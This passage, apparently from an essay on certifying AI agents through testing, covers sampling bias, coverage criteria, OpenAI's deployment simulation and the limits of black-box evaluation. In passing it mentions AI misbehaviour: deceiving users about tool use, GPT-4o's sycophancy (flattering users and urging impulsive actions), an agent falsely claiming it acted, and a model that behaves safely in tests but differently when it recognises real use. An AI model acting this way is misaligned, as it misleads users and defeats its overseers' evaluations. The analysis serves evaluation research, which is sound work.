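σ is the standard deviation of G, which measures the spread of outcomes. Meng calls ρ the data defect correlation, and it measures how strongly selection and failure are correlated. The test overstates the failure rate when failing conversations are more likely to be selected (ρ is positive) and understates it when they are less likely to be (ρ is negative). The formula is plain algebra and holds without any assumption about probability, but it requires the certifier to judge each selected conversation correctly.

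Now suppose that the refund agent's true failure rate is 2%, and that a certifier chooses 10,000 of the year's 10 million conversations, of which 1% fail. The share sampled is 0.001, so the middle factor is √999, or 31.6. The spread of outcomes is √(0.02 × 0.98), or 0.14. The error is −0.01, and the correlation must therefore be:

ρ = −0.01/(31.6 × 0.14) = −0.0023

A correlation of that size, which researchers in most fields would round to zero, means that a failing conversation was only half as likely to be chosen as a passing one. The test contains 100 failures, where a random draw would contain about 200. Random draws from 10 million conversations also produce some correlation by chance, but typically only about 1/√N, or 0.0003.

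A random sample of m conversations has a typical error of σ/√m, which here is 0.14/√m. When m is 196, this error is 0.01, the same as for the certifier's 10,000 chosen cases. The chosen cases therefore estimate the failure rate about as well as 196 random ones.

The certifier would report a much more confident result. For 10,000 cases with 1% failures, the usual formula for a random sample gives a 95% interval of 0.8% to 1.2%, but the true rate is about ten standard errors from the estimate.

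### Why more cases of the same kind don't help

Choosing 100,000 cases instead of 10,000 would not reduce the error if the certifier is still half as likely to choose a failing conversation as a passing one. The failure rate among the chosen cases would still be 1%, and they would still be worth about 196 random ones. Only the reported interval would change, narrowing to between 0.94% and 1.06%. Even 5 million cases, half of the year's traffic, would show a failure rate of 1% if the certifier chose them this way.

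Testing more cases doesn't reduce the error here, because the correlation grows as the certifier applies the same preference to more cases. The middle factor in Meng's formula shrinks as the share sampled grows, which would reduce the error if the correlation stayed the same. But at 100,000 cases the correlation is −0.0072, about three times as large as before, which cancels the gain.

Meng's main example is the 2016 US presidential election. A large survey suggested a correlation of about −0.005 between being a Trump voter and reporting it. At that correlation, responses from 1% of eligible voters, about 2.3 million people, would estimate Trump's vote share no better than a random sample of about 400. Meng warns that collecting more data of this kind makes us more confident in a wrong estimate.

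Meng could calculate the correlation ρ because the election result gave him the true vote shares. A certifier can't do this before release, because ρ depends on how the agent would behave in the conversations that nobody tested. If the certifier wrote the test conversations instead of choosing real ones, those conversations aren't part of the population, so the formula can't even describe their error without a further assumption about which real conversations they represent.

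Certifiers often argue that the real failure rate must be lower than the test's because they picked hard cases. This is valid if ρ is positive, meaning that the agent fails more often on the chosen cases than on ordinary ones. But a case that seems hard to the certifier may not be hard for the agent. Suppose the certifier writes 300 cunning attempts at manipulation, and the supplier has trained the agent on thousands of similar ones. The agent may pass all 300 and still pay out wrongly when an honest customer mixes up two order numbers.

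The table below shows how much depends on this, assuming that the certifier picks 300 conversations, all of them pass, and the picks are independent apart from the stated preference.

| Chance of picking a failing conversation, relative to a passing one | Highest failure rate compatible with 300 passes, at 95% confidence |
|---|---|
| Twice as high | 0.5% |
| Equal (a random draw) | 1.0% |
| Half as high | 2.0% |
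| A tenth as high | 9.1% |
| A hundredth as high | 50% |
| Zero | No limit |

A certifier willing to defend one of these rows can state a numerical claim, but the test results can't show which row is right. A supplier with a stake in the outcome has a reason to prefer the lower rows, but the haphazard-selection experiments suggest that a certifier with no such motive could also end up in one of them.

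### Repair by reweighting

If the certifier knows how its cases differ from real use, it can correct for the difference. Suppose that 9,000 of the 10,000 chosen conversations were plain requests, of which 45 failed (0.5%), and 1,000 were disputes in which the customer contested the shop's records, of which 55 failed (5.5%). Together they show the 1% failure rate. But the shop's logs show that disputes make up 30% of real conversations, not 10%. Weighting each rate by its real share gives:

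0.7 × 0.5% + 0.3 × 5.5% = 2.0%

This recovers the true rate. The 95% interval is about 1.6% to 2.4%, and the 10,000 cases estimate the rate as accurately as nearly 4,000 random ones would, instead of 196.

Auditors use the same method when they divide a population into groups, or strata. Under ISA 530, they can project results from one stratum only to the items in that stratum, and they add up the projections to get a figure for the whole population.

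Reweighting works only if the certifier knows the real shares and if, within each group, selection is unrelated to failure. If the certifier chose the more polite disputes, and the agent really fails in 10% of all disputes, the true overall failure rate is 3.35%, but the reweighted figure is still 2%. Meng extends the formula to weighted averages, where data quality also depends on the weights, so poorly chosen weights can leave much of the error in place.

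Weighting also can't help when a group contains no cases, for example if none of the chosen conversations included a photo. Groups with very few cases are almost as bad. If the certifier had tested only ten disputes, a single failure would move the overall estimate by three percentage points.

### Repair by assuming that similar cases behave alike

A certifier can also argue that the agent's behaviour depends on a few known features of a conversation, such as the language, the amount and whether the customer disputes the record. If so, each test case provides evidence about all real conversations that share its features, and how the certifier picked the cases hardly matters as long as they cover the relevant combinations.

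This goes further than the FRC's rule allows for the picked items alone, but it can be reasonable. Auditors also combine evidence from several sources, and an engineer may have good reason to say that the payment tool handles $40 and $41 refunds in the same way. The reasons are much weaker for the language model, because nobody has a complete list of the features that affect its behaviour. The assumption is that no unlisted feature matters, and the picked cases can't test that if they all share the same unlisted features.

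A small random sample can test a failure rate predicted from cases picked by judgement. Suppose the certifier predicts a rate of 1% from its 10,000 picked cases and then draws 1,000 real conversations at random. If the prediction is right, about 10 should fail, and the chance of seeing 20 or more failures is only about 0.3%. If the true rate is 2%, about 20 should fail. When the prediction and the random sample disagree, the certifier should trust the random sample. Meng argues that small samples of high quality deserve far more weight than their size suggests.

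### Repair by sampling from real traffic

The most direct fix is to draw the cases from real use instead of picking them. Williams and colleagues at OpenAI did this in a deployment simulation, in which an unreleased model answers real ChatGPT messages. They also showed how much this improves on picking by comparing the simulation with a set of picked cases from the same source. That set, called Challenging Prompts, consists of real prompts that had previously led models to misbehave, and OpenAI uses it in its regular safety reports.

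The researchers analysed about 1.3 million conversations from four releases between August 2025 and March 2026. For GPT-5.4, they tracked 20 kinds of misbehaviour, from sexual content to deceiving users about tool use, and had another model grade the replies. They fixed their predictions for GPT-5.4 before looking at the real rates.

In 13 of the cases that allowed a comparison, the real rate of a misbehaviour changed by a factor of at least 1.5 from one model to the next. The simulation correctly predicted whether the rate would rise or fall in 12 of them. Challenging Prompts did so in seven, about as well as a coin toss. The sample is small, but the result is consistent with Meng's formula. Prompts that made earlier models fail are a distorted selection, and the distortion may not stay the same for a new model.

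The simulation also estimates rates of misbehaviour. Across 60 combinations of misbehaviour and release, its predictions correlated with the real rates at 0.91 on a logarithmic scale and were generally within a factor of two to five of them. The researchers could get rates from Challenging Prompts only by fitting a line relating earlier models' test results to their real rates. Even then, the simulation was closer for six of the nine kinds of misbehaviour they could compare.

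However, simply assuming that GPT-5.4 would misbehave as often as its predecessor took much less work and gave predictions that were no worse overall. The simulation was closer in 11 of the 20 categories, and in eight of the 11 categories where the rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5. Its advantage therefore lies mainly in detecting changes, which is where a certifier most needs help.

Sampling from traffic still involves selection. For privacy reasons, the researchers used only conversations from people who let OpenAI use their data to improve its models. If people with sensitive problems tend to refuse, and models handle those problems worse, selection and failure are correlated again. PCAOB warns auditors that sampling the recorded items in an account can't reveal items the company failed to record. Similarly, a sample of consenting users can't show how models handle the conversations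 of people who refused.

The messages also come from people who were talking to an older model, so they can miss new uses. For GPT-5.4 this mattered less than one might expect, since the largest remaining error would have been a factor of about 2.5 without the differences between the simulated and real environments. But successive versions of ChatGPT have much the same users, whereas a shop that replaces human staff with an agent has only records of how customers write to humans. Those customers may well write differently to a machine.

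The simulation also generates only one reply per conversation. The researchers found no meaningful improvement when they simulated several turns, but a customer who wears down a refund agent over several turns would be a harder case for this method than most ChatGPT users.

Outside certifiers usually have no access to private logs, so Williams and colleagues repeated the exercise with WildChat, a public collection of chatbot conversations. The predictions were weaker but still informative. To certify a refund agent, though, a certifier would need public conversations about refunds or an agreement to draw from the shop's own logs.

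### What judgement can find that random draws miss

Even a perfect sample of real traffic is a poor way to look for rare disasters. Suppose one conversation in a million contains a forged approval note, which makes the agent pay out whatever sum the customer names. The shop would see about ten such conversations a year. A random sample of 10,000 conversations has a 1% chance of including one, and the certifier would need to sample about 3 million for a 95% chance. A tester who knows how fraudsters work could think of the forged note in an afternoon.

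The best argument for picking cases by judgement is that it can capture rare, extreme risks, and OpenAI's researchers accept this. Williams and colleagues call traditional evaluations crucial for capturing such risks and for stress-testing. OpenAI rates traditional evaluations as better than simulation for severe but infrequent harms, and simulation as better for the range of risks likely to appear in everyday traffic.

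Auditors use both methods and keep the results separate. Under AS 2315, they individually examine any item for which they can't justify accepting sampling risk, such as one large enough to distort the accounts by itself. Those items are not part of the sample. They project the errors found in the sample onto the items it was drawn from, then add the errors from the individually examined items at their actual value.

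A certifier who pooled the random conversations with the attacks would produce a meaningless number. If none of 300 random conversations fail and 30 of 300 attacks succeed, the combined failure rate is 5%. That rate doesn't measure how often the system fails with the shop's customers or with its attackers, and the certifier could raise or lower it by running more of one kind of test.

An auditor can examine every payment above $1 million in last year's accounts and have no sampling risk for that group, but a certifier can't examine every forged note that someone might send next year. If an agent passes tests with 50 forged notes, the certifier can conclude only that it resists those 50.

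When an attack succeeds, the certifier can combine judgement with sampling. ISA 530 suggests that auditors who find several errors with a common feature might identify all the items in the population with that feature and test those too. The certifier can do the same with the shop's logs. Suppose the agent pays out on 30% of forged notes, and a search finds that 400 of last year's 10 million conversations contained one. The shop can expect about 120 wrongful payments a year from this fault, if the tester's forgeries are about as convincing as the real ones and the trick doesn't spread.

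## Does covering every category of case make a test set adequate?

A certifier who can't sample real traffic might instead list every kind of conversation the refund agent could face and test each one. Programmers have long tested ordinary software in a similar way, using an adequacy criterion, which is a rule for deciding when a set of tests is sufficient. One such rule is that the tests must run every line of the program. Since the 1970s, researchers have studied what passing such a set of tests proves about a program, and how well the criteria work at finding faults.

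### When passing would prove correctness

In *Toward a theory of test data selection* (1975), Goodenough and Gerhart asked when success on selected tests would show that a program has no errors. They proposed two conditions, which Zhu, Hall and May explain in *Software Unit Test Coverage and Adequacy*, a 1997 survey. A criterion for choosing tests is reliable if a program that passes one test set satisfying the criterion passes them all. It is valid if, for every error in the program, at least one test set that satisfies the criterion can reveal that error.

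Together, these conditions imply that a program has no errors if it passes one test set that satisfies the criterion. If the program did contain an error, some other set satisfying the criterion would reveal it, because the criterion is valid. But the program must also pass that set, because the criterion is reliable, which is a contradiction.

Either condition is easy to meet alone, but meeting both is hard. Suppose the refund agent fails only in some disputes. The criterion "any 300 conversations" is valid, since some sets of 300 include a failing dispute, but it isn't reliable, since other sets don't. The agent passes every set chosen by the criterion "300 conversations about lost parcels", so that criterion is reliable, but it isn't valid because it can't reveal the fault. Weyuker and Ostrand showed in 1980 that any criterion meets at least one of the conditions for a given program. Howden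 had shown in 1976 that no computable criterion can meet both in general, and researchers turned to practical approximations.

In 1986 Weyuker listed properties that any sensible criterion for test adequacy should have. Some are obvious: every program should have an adequate test set, an empty set should never be adequate, and adding tests to an adequate set should not make it inadequate. Others serve as warnings that two programs may need different tests even if they behave alike or have a similar structure, and that adequate tests of a whole program may be inadequate for its parts, or vice versa. So testing the refund agent's language model alone doesn't replace testing the full system, and last month's test set may not be sufficient for this month's version. Critics objected that Weyuker's properties can't distinguish between most of the criteria in use, so they are of little help in choosing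 one.

### Letting one case stand for a whole class

Any test plan based on categories assumes that the tested members of a category represent the others. Marie-Claude Gaudel and her colleagues stated this assumption as the uniformity hypothesis, which says that if a program handles one member of a class correctly, it handles them all correctly. Their regularity hypothesis says that if a program is correct on all inputs up to some level of complexity, it is also correct on more complex ones. Zhu and colleagues point out that nobody can prove the regularity hypothesis in its general form, confirm it by experiment, or determine the right level of complexity.

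An engineer can often justify uniformity for the payment tool by reading its code, but has much less basis for assuming it of the language model. Without that assumption, the certifier has to sample within each category. Suppose it tests 300 cases, ten drawn at random from each of 30 categories, and sees no failures. By the zero-failure formula, the agent could still fail in up to 26% of conversations in any one category. With only one case per category, the limit would be 95%. To rule out a 1% failure rate separately in every category, the certifier would need 299 clean cases in each, or 8,970 in total.

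### Covering the code

The most common criteria for ordinary software are based on its code. Statement coverage is the share of the program's instructions that the tests run. Branch coverage is the share of decision outcomes that the tests trigger, and full branch coverage requires each "if" to turn out both true and false.

Aviation guidance for the most critical flight software calls for a stricter criterion, modified condition/decision coverage (MC/DC). Here the tests must also show that each condition in a decision can change the outcome on its own. Suppose the shop's payment tool pays when the return is within 30 days *or* the item is faulty, *and* the shop hasn't already refunded the order. A single paid refund can run every statement, and one payment and one refusal cover both branches. MC/DC needs four cases:

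| Within 30 days | Item faulty | Not yet refunded | Tool pays |
|---|---|---|---|
| No | Yes | No | No |
| No | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| No | No | Yes | No |
| Yes | No | Yes | Yes |

The first two rows differ only in whether the shop has already paid, the middle two only in whether the item is faulty, and the last two only in the date. This isolates the effect of each condition with half of the eight possible combinations.

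But all of these criteria are based on the existing code. If the shop's policy also excludes gift cards and the programmer forgot that rule, the tests can reach 100% on every measure without including a gift card. To find the omission, the tester has to work from the policy, which is why Zhu and colleagues recommend combining information from the program and its specification.

Tests can also miss faults in code that they run. Suppose the tool should hold refunds above $200 for approval, but the programmer typed 250 by mistake. Testing a $50 refund and a $500 refund covers every branch, and both tests pass because the tool correctly pays the first and holds the second. But the tool would also pay a $230 refund without approval.

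### Planting faults to test the tests

Mutation testing checks whether a test set would detect small mistakes in a program. A tool makes many copies of the program, called mutants, each with one small change. If a test produces a different result on a mutant than on the original, it "kills" the mutant. The mutation score is the share of mutants killed, leaving out those that behave exactly like the original. If 10 of 100 mutants are equivalent to the original and the tests kill 72, the score is 72/90, or 80%.

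In the payment tool, one mutant might replace "more than 250" with "at least 250". The mutant and the original give the same results on the $50 and $500 tests, and differ only on a refund of exactly $250. A tester who adds that case will see that the original pays the refund without approval, and so find the typing error.

This works because the planted change was close to the real fault. Mutation testing assumes that competent programmers write nearly correct programs, and that tests that catch simple faults usually catch complex ones too. Zhu and colleagues call both assumptions very strong. The first has no clear counterpart for a language model, whose faults come from training rather than a programmer's slips. Mutation testing also takes a lot of work. The number of mutants grows roughly with the square of the program's length, and people have to examine many of the mutants that the tests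 don't catch, since no general method can decide whether a mutant is equivalent to the original program.

Fault seeding uses planted faults to estimate how many real ones remain. Suppose an engineer secretly adds 20 faults to a program, and testers find 15 of them along with six real ones. If real faults are as easy to find as planted ones, the testers have found three quarters of both, so the program had about eight real faults and about two remain. But Zhu and colleagues report that planted faults are generally much easier to find than real ones. If the testers found only 30% of the real faults, the program had 20 and 14 remain.

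To try this on the refund agent, a certifier could have a colleague prepare ten altered versions, each with one bad instruction, such as "pay if the customer mentions a lawyer". If the 300 test conversations expose only four of the ten, the test set is clearly weak. Exposing all ten is less informative, because faults that arise in training may be subtler than a bad instruction.

### Does coverage predict fault finding?

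Inozemtseva and Holmes (2014) tested the code criteria on a large scale in *Coverage Is Not Strongly Correlated with Test Suite Effectiveness*. They took five Java programs of up to 724,000 lines, each with hundreds or thousands of tests written by its developers. They drew 31,000 random suites of 3 to 3,000 tests from those developer-written tests, then measured each suite's coverage and the share of mutants it killed.

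Coverage always predicted effectiveness less well when Inozemtseva and Holmes compared only suites of the same size, because larger suites both cover more code and kill more mutants. Across suites of all sizes, the Kendall correlation, which measures how closely two rankings agree (1 is perfect agreement and 0 is none), was between 0.79 and 0.95, depending on the program and the type of coverage. When they compared only suites of the same size, it fell from 0.85 to about zero for Joda Time, a library for handling dates, and from 0.94 to between 0.46 and 0.85 for Apache POI, which handles Microsoft documents.

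Stricter types of coverage predicted a test suite's effectiveness no better than simple ones. Inozemtseva and Holmes therefore suggested that aviation's MC/DC requirement may raise costs without necessarily raising quality. Their evidence for this is limited because they measured a related criterion rather than MC/DC. Their suites also rarely reached very high coverage, where some earlier studies had found a relationship between coverage and effectiveness.

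Six years later Holmes co-wrote a reply, *Revisiting the Relationship Between Fault Detection, Test Adequacy Criteria, and Test Set Size* (Chen, Gopinath and colleagues, 2020), which argues that comparing random test suites of a fixed size is misleading. Size and coverage rise together, so holding size constant necessarily weakens the correlation between coverage and fault finding. Developers also write as many tests as they need to exercise a feature or reproduce a bug, rather than drawing a fixed number at random.

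Chen and colleagues compared ways of choosing tests, using 231 real faults in Java programs. For each fault, they went through the developers' tests in random order and kept each one that covered something new, until no test added coverage. They repeated this 100 times per fault, and did the same keeping tests that killed new mutants. On average, tests chosen for coverage found the fault more often than the same number of random tests, and at least as often as tests chosen to kill mutants. Once no remaining test added coverage, choosing further tests to kill mutants gave the best results.

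They also removed the tests that added no coverage from test sets that found the fault, and the smaller sets lost a substantial part of their ability to find it. This is direct evidence against the uniformity hypothesis, since a test that seemed redundant was often the one that found the fault. Sets reduced by mutation score mostly kept their ability to find it. But mutation also has critics, and Alblwi, Ayad and Mili (2024), in *Mutation Coverage is not Strongly Correlated with Mutation Coverage*, note that no coverage measure has become the gold standard.

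The two studies disagree less than their titles suggest. Inozemtseva and Holmes also consider coverage useful for finding the under-tested parts of a program, but they object to using a high score as proof of quality. A certifier can likewise use a list of 30 categories to decide what to test next, but can't infer a failure rate from having covered them all.

### Dividing cases into categories or drawing them at random

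A certifier who uses coverage as a guide to choosing cases still has to decide how many to choose that way. In partition testing, the tester divides all possible inputs into classes and takes some cases from each, rather than drawing at random from the whole population of inputs, as in random testing.

The chance that n random cases reveal at least one failure is 1 − (1 − θ)^n, where θ is the overall failure rate. With partition testing, the chance depends on the failure rate θᵢ in each class and the number of cases nᵢ taken from it:

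1 − (1 − θ₁)^n₁ × (1 − θ₂)^n₂ × … × (1 − θₖ)^nₖ

In 1984 Duran and Ntafos compared random testing with partition testing by simulation. In one set of runs, each class of inputs had a 2% chance of failing at least 98% of the time, and otherwise failed less than 5% of the time. They found that 100 random tests revealed more failures than 50 partition tests did. Since random tests should take less effort to produce, they concluded that random testing would reveal more for the same effort. Hamlet and Taylor found this conclusion counterintuitive and ran more extensive simulations in 1990, but their results supported it.

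For example, suppose the refund agent's conversations fall into 100 equally common classes, and the agent fails half the time in one class and never in the others. Running one test per class, 100 in all, finds the fault 50% of the time. A hundred random tests find it only 39% of the time, but 200 find it 63% of the time. If the same failures were spread evenly over all the classes, 100 tests chosen by either method would find one 39% of the time. Testing every class therefore helps when failures are concentrated in some classes, but the tester doesn't know beforehand whether they are.

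Zhu and colleagues call Duran and Ntafos's choice of failure rates rather arbitrary. They also describe a 1993 analysis by Tsoukalas and colleagues of how confidently partition testing and random testing can each limit the cost of failures. Partition testing generally makes a given level of confidence easier to reach, though random testing can do much better when the partition tester takes only one case per class. If no test fails, the best allocation gives each class a number of cases proportional to its frequency times the cost of a failure in that class.

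Suppose 1% of the shop's conversations are chargeback disputes, in which the customer has already asked the bank to reverse the payment. The agent wrongly pays a refund as well in half of these disputes, which adds up to 50,000 wrongful payments a year. A random sample of 300 conversations will contain about three disputes and miss the fault 22% of the time. If 30 test cases were all disputes, the chance that the agent would pass every one is about one in a billion. Under Tsoukalas's rule, disputes should get about 28 of the 300 cases if a failure in a dispute costs ten times as much as a failure elsewhere.

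But the certifier can write cases about disputes only if someone has thought of them. The table below compares three ways to use 300 cases. It assumes that the certifier's list has 30 categories and that cases written for other categories never turn into disputes. The last column also assumes an 80% chance that disputes are on the list.

| Test plan | Chance of missing the fault if disputes are listed | If they aren't listed | Overall |
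|---|---|---|---|
| 300 random cases | 22% | 22% | 22% |
| 10 cases in each category | 0.1% | 100% | 20% |
| 150 random cases, plus 5 in each category | 1.5% | 47% | 11% |

The mixed plan roughly halves the overall risk because the random cases partly compensate for an incomplete list. They would compensate much less if the fault were rarer.

### Finding faults or delivering reliability

Judging a test set by whether it finds *a* fault treats all faults alike. *Evaluating testing methods by delivered reliability* (Frankl, Hamlet and colleagues, 1998) compares debug testing, which looks for faults, with operational testing, which simulates normal use. An earlier version, *Choosing a Testing Method to Deliver Reliability*, judges each method by how reliable the program is after developers have fixed every failure the tests revealed.

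Counting wrongful payments instead of faults can change which method looks better. Suppose the agent has the chargeback fault and also 20 rare weaknesses, each of which causes ten wrongful payments a year. A skilled tester who finds all 20 but misses the chargeback fault would find more faults than random testing, but fixing them would reduce wrongful payments only from 50,200 a year to 50,000. Three hundred random conversations would probably reveal none of the 20, but they have a 78% chance of revealing the chargeback fault, and fixing it would leave only 200 wrongful payments a year. But if each rare weakness let a fraudster take a thousand times as much as a typical chargeback customer, the skilled tester would save the shop more money.

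Developers can benefit from either method, because they can fix the faults they find. A certifier who issues a statement about the finished agent also needs an estimate of the faults that remain. A list of repaired faults doesn't provide that estimate, so the repaired version has to be tested on a new random sample of cases.

### What to cover in an AI system

Code coverage still works for the payment tool, but not for the language model. The model's knowledge is in its numerical weights, and it runs largely the same code whether it approves a refund or refuses one, so a single conversation can cover nearly all of that code.

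"DeepXplore", a 2017 paper on testing neural networks, proposed neuron coverage as a substitute for code coverage. Neuron coverage is the share of a network's neurons (its small computing units) that at least one test activates above a chosen threshold. Others soon developed finer versions, but the idea lost favour as researchers found that tests with higher neuron coverage didn't reliably find more faults. A model's behaviour depends on how its neurons act together, so activating a neuron isn't equivalent to running a branch of a program. The score also changes with the threshold the tester chooses.

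Evaluators of language models more often work from lists of harms, such as leaking a customer's address, or of uses, such as a customer reporting a lost parcel. Combining the two is useful because an agent may protect addresses in ordinary conversations but reveal them when someone claims to be collecting a parcel for a neighbour.

Testing every combination of features is impractical, as in the earlier example of ten features with four possible values each, but software testers have criteria that need far fewer tests. "Each choice used" requires every value to appear at least once, which takes as few as four tests. "Base choice" starts from one normal conversation and changes one feature at a time to each of its other values, which takes 31. Neither criterion reliably finds faults that depend on two features together. For example, the 31 base-choice cases would include a Portuguese conversation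 and a chargeback, but not a chargeback in Portuguese.

*How should evaluators test AI systems (as opposed to models)?* (2026), from Singapore's AI safety institute, advises evaluators to map all categories and variations first and then choose a suitable number of cases from each. The cases should cover the relevant topics, kinds of failure, levels of difficulty and kinds of users, with more edge cases for riskier systems. They should include both ordinary and malicious requests. The institute's examples of failures include an agent that processes the wrong refund and one that falsely claims to have taken an action.

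The institute also recommends breaking down the results by category so that a good average doesn't hide a bad category. In the chargeback example, the overall pass rate could be 99.5% even if the pass rate in disputes were 50%. The institute advises accepting no failures of certain kinds during testing. If one appears, the developer must fix it and the evaluator must then test again.

This advice is sensible, but covering every category can conflict with representing ordinary use. A test set with ten cases in every category covers rare categories well but overrepresents them, so the certifier must weight the results by how common each category is before reporting an overall rate. The advice also depends on the map being complete. The institute suggests comparing artificial test data with real user logs and known edge cases, and having experts check the data. These checks should reveal some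 omissions, but the institute gives no way to tell when the map contains everything that matters.

### A behaviour missing from the list

The omitted category need not be rare. On April 25, 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then a main model in ChatGPT, that made it noticeably more sycophantic. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that, besides flattering users, the model validated their doubts, fuelled anger and urged impulsive actions. OpenAI says such behavior can raise safety concerns, including about mental health. ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users at the time, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*. The company began withdrawing the update on April 28.

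OpenAI tested the update before release, but those tests did not include a specific evaluation for sycophancy. More cases in the existing categories would not have filled that gap. The episode also fits Weyuker's warning about similar programs, since tests that were good enough for one version of GPT-4o could miss a new problem in the next. The software developer Simon Willison noted that ChatGPT's version of the model had received five major updates since its launch (Willison, 2025).

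Random sampling alone might not have helped either. Even a small sample of ordinary conversations could have contained many examples of sycophancy, but a reviewer who checks only for dangerous instructions and factual errors will pass a reply that warmly encourages a bad decision. A list of categories therefore limits both which cases the certifier chooses and what reviewers look for in the responses.

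According to Constellation Research's *OpenAI delivers postmortem on GPT-4o's sycophancy* (2025), OpenAI concluded that it should test for behaviour and personality problems as it would for any other safety risk. That adds a category to the list. To find other missing categories, a certifier could have reviewers read a random sample of conversations without a checklist and note anything a customer or the shop might object to. They might notice that the refund agent pays refunds correctly but also tells customers to dispute the charge with their bank.

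## Can any finite set of tests certify behaviour on untested inputs?

Most inputs remain untested, however many categories a certifier lists. How much a certifier can infer about those inputs from the tests depends on which other systems would have given the same answers. In 2026 several groups of theorists calculated how many tests a certifier needs under different assumptions about those other systems.

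Back de Luca and Fountoulakis (2026), in *Certification from Examples is Hard for Circuits and Transformers under Minimal Overparametrization*, ask for the strongest result, that the system is right on every input. They start from a class of functions that the system might compute, each of which gives one answer per input. They define a certificate as a set of inputs with correct answers that only one function in the class fits. If the system computes a function in that class and gives all those answers, it must also be right on every other input.

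Such a certificate can be very small. Suppose the shop's payment tool handles whole-dollar refunds from $1 to $1,000, and the certifier knows that it pays every refund up to some limit and refuses every larger one. The limit should be $200. If the tool pays $200 and refuses $201, its limit must be $200, so two tests are enough to establish what it does with the other 998 amounts.

Now suppose the certifier can't rule out that the tool has a single exception, one amount at which it does the opposite of what it should. There are 1,000 possible faulty tools of this kind, one for each amount. A test at $57 rules out only the tool with an exception at $57, so the certifier has to test all 1,000 amounts, even if the tool is the same one as before.

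Back de Luca and Fountoulakis's proofs use the same argument. Suppose the class contains many alternatives to the correct function, each wrong only within its own block of inputs, and the blocks don't overlap. Each example then rules out at most one alternative, so a certificate must contain at least as many examples as there are alternatives, however the examples are chosen.

### How one extra gate creates so many alternatives

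The proof for circuits uses threshold gates, which multiply each input by a weight, add up the results and output 1 if the total reaches a set threshold and 0 otherwise. Suppose each input to the circuit has n yes/no features, x₁ to xₙ, written as 1 or 0. A single gate can recognise any given pattern of these features. To recognise "yes, no, yes" in the first three, it computes x₁ − x₂ + x₃ and checks whether the total reaches 2, which happens only for that pattern.

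A designer can connect this gate to the circuit's final gate with a weight large enough to override all the other inputs. The circuit then gives a fixed answer whenever the pattern occurs and behaves as before otherwise. The t chosen features have 2^t possible patterns, and the extra gate can be set to recognise any one of them. So for any function that a circuit of s gates can compute, the circuits with s + 1 gates include 2^t alternatives, each wrong on a different block of inputs.

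If t covers all the features, each block is a single input, so the certificate must include every possible input, which is about a million examples for 20 features and over a trillion for 40. But if the certifier knows that the circuit has at most s gates, some of these functions have certificates whose size grows only as a fixed power of n. The larger certificate is needed whenever the certifier can't rule out the extra gate, even if the tested circuit doesn't contain it.

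Back de Luca and Fountoulakis prove a similar result for transformers, the type of network behind most language models. Their construction adds six numbers to the model's internal record of each position in the input, and one attention head, a component that combines information from different positions. The head checks whether any position breaks the pattern and outputs a match signal if none does. The proof covers a simplified transformer that gives yes/no answers, and applies whenever a slightly smaller model of that kind could also have produced the correct behaviour, which is probably true of many large models.

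### Trained models that passed every check

The alternatives in the proof are artificial, so Back de Luca and Fountoulakis also looked at what training produces. They trained 150 small transformers at each of three sizes to judge whether a proposed sum of two binary numbers was correct. The training included help with intermediate steps such as carries. They kept only the models that made no errors on two checks, one from the training data and one from separate validation data. For ten-digit numbers, each check contained 240,000 examples.

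They then tested the models on pairs of numbers held out from training. Each pair came with its correct sum and every version of that sum with one wrong digit.

| Binary digits per number | Held-out examples | Models with errors, out of 150 | Median errors among those models | Fewest examples that expose them all |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 163,840 | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| 10 | 3,145,728 | 10 | 5 | 10 |
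| 12 | 58,720,256 | 44 | 15.5 | 40 |

At ten digits, no two of the ten faulty models failed on the same held-out example, so exposing them all takes ten examples, one per model. But choosing those ten requires knowing which examples the models get wrong. A certifier who draws held-out examples at random needs 3,010,601, about 96% of the total, to have a 95% chance of exposing all ten models. The number is so high because one model had only one error, and a random sample has a 95% chance of including that error only if it contains 95% of the held-out examples. Even a model with five errors takes about 1.4 million random examples to expose with 95% probability.

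The researchers also tried a more targeted search, using only correct sums and sums with an error in one of the three highest digits. At ten digits, this third of the examples contained 90% of the places where models went wrong. At twelve digits it contained 80%, and one faulty model made no errors on these examples.

The lack of shared errors is weak evidence for the worst case, because the ten faulty models made only 72 errors among more than three million examples, and errors scattered at random would almost never coincide. At twelve digits, some models did share errors, although even one shared error would have been unlikely if errors were scattered at random. Trained models may therefore tend to fail on some of the same inputs, which would make them easier to certify than the theory suggests.

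The errors were also very rare. A refund agent that failed as often as the median faulty model at ten digits would make about 16 wrongful payments in 10 million conversations. If the 240,000 validation examples were independent random draws, seeing no failures among them would put an upper bound of 0.00125% on the failure rate. The worst of the ten models failed on 0.0009% of the held-out examples, which is below that bound. The checks supported a low failure rate for all of these models, but anyone who concluded that the models made no errors would have been wrong.

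### When a bounded failure rate is enough

A certifier might reasonably settle for a low failure rate, and Back de Luca and Fountoulakis concede that this is much easier to certify. If the certificate allows errors on a fixed *share* of inputs, the number of examples needed grows only with the logarithm of the number of functions in the class, but the separate-blocks argument still applies if the certificate must limit the *number* of errors. The table shows what their results imply for circuits when the certifier can't rule out one extra gate.

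| Yes/no features | Examples needed to rule out any error | Examples needed to rule out more than 1,000 wrong inputs | Wrong inputs that a 1% guarantee allows |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 1.05 million | at least 512 | 10,000 |
| 30 | 1.07 billion | at least 524,288 | 11 million |
| 40 | 1.1 trillion | at least 537 million | 11 billion |

In *When Can We Conclude a Dangerous Capability is Absent?*, Bukkapatnam and Karuturi apply the rate approach to dangerous capabilities. They treat "the model can't do this" as the claim that its success rate is below a chosen threshold, which a certifier can test statistically. *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (2026) takes the opposite view, that a 99.9% score is less informative than the 0.1% of cases that failed, because a safety claim has to rule out such failures.

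Which view is right depends on how much harm one failure can do and whether anyone is looking for failures. The shop can budget for a few wrongful refunds of up to $200. But a 0.1% failure rate is little reassurance if a single answer could help someone build a weapon, or if a fraudster who finds one of the 11 billion wrong inputs can use it every day. The failure rate may also be higher in real use than in tests if the mix of inputs differs.

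### A behaviour that is rare in tests and common in use

Srivastava (2026), in *Fundamental Limits of Black-Box Safety Evaluation*, calculates how far wrong an estimate can be when the mix of inputs in use differs from the mix in testing. The calculation compares a safe system with an unsafe one that behaves identically unless some hidden condition holds. The condition might be that the model recognises a real customer, but it can also be innocent, as in Srivastava's example of a self-driving car that rarely met snow in testing and is then used in a snowy region.

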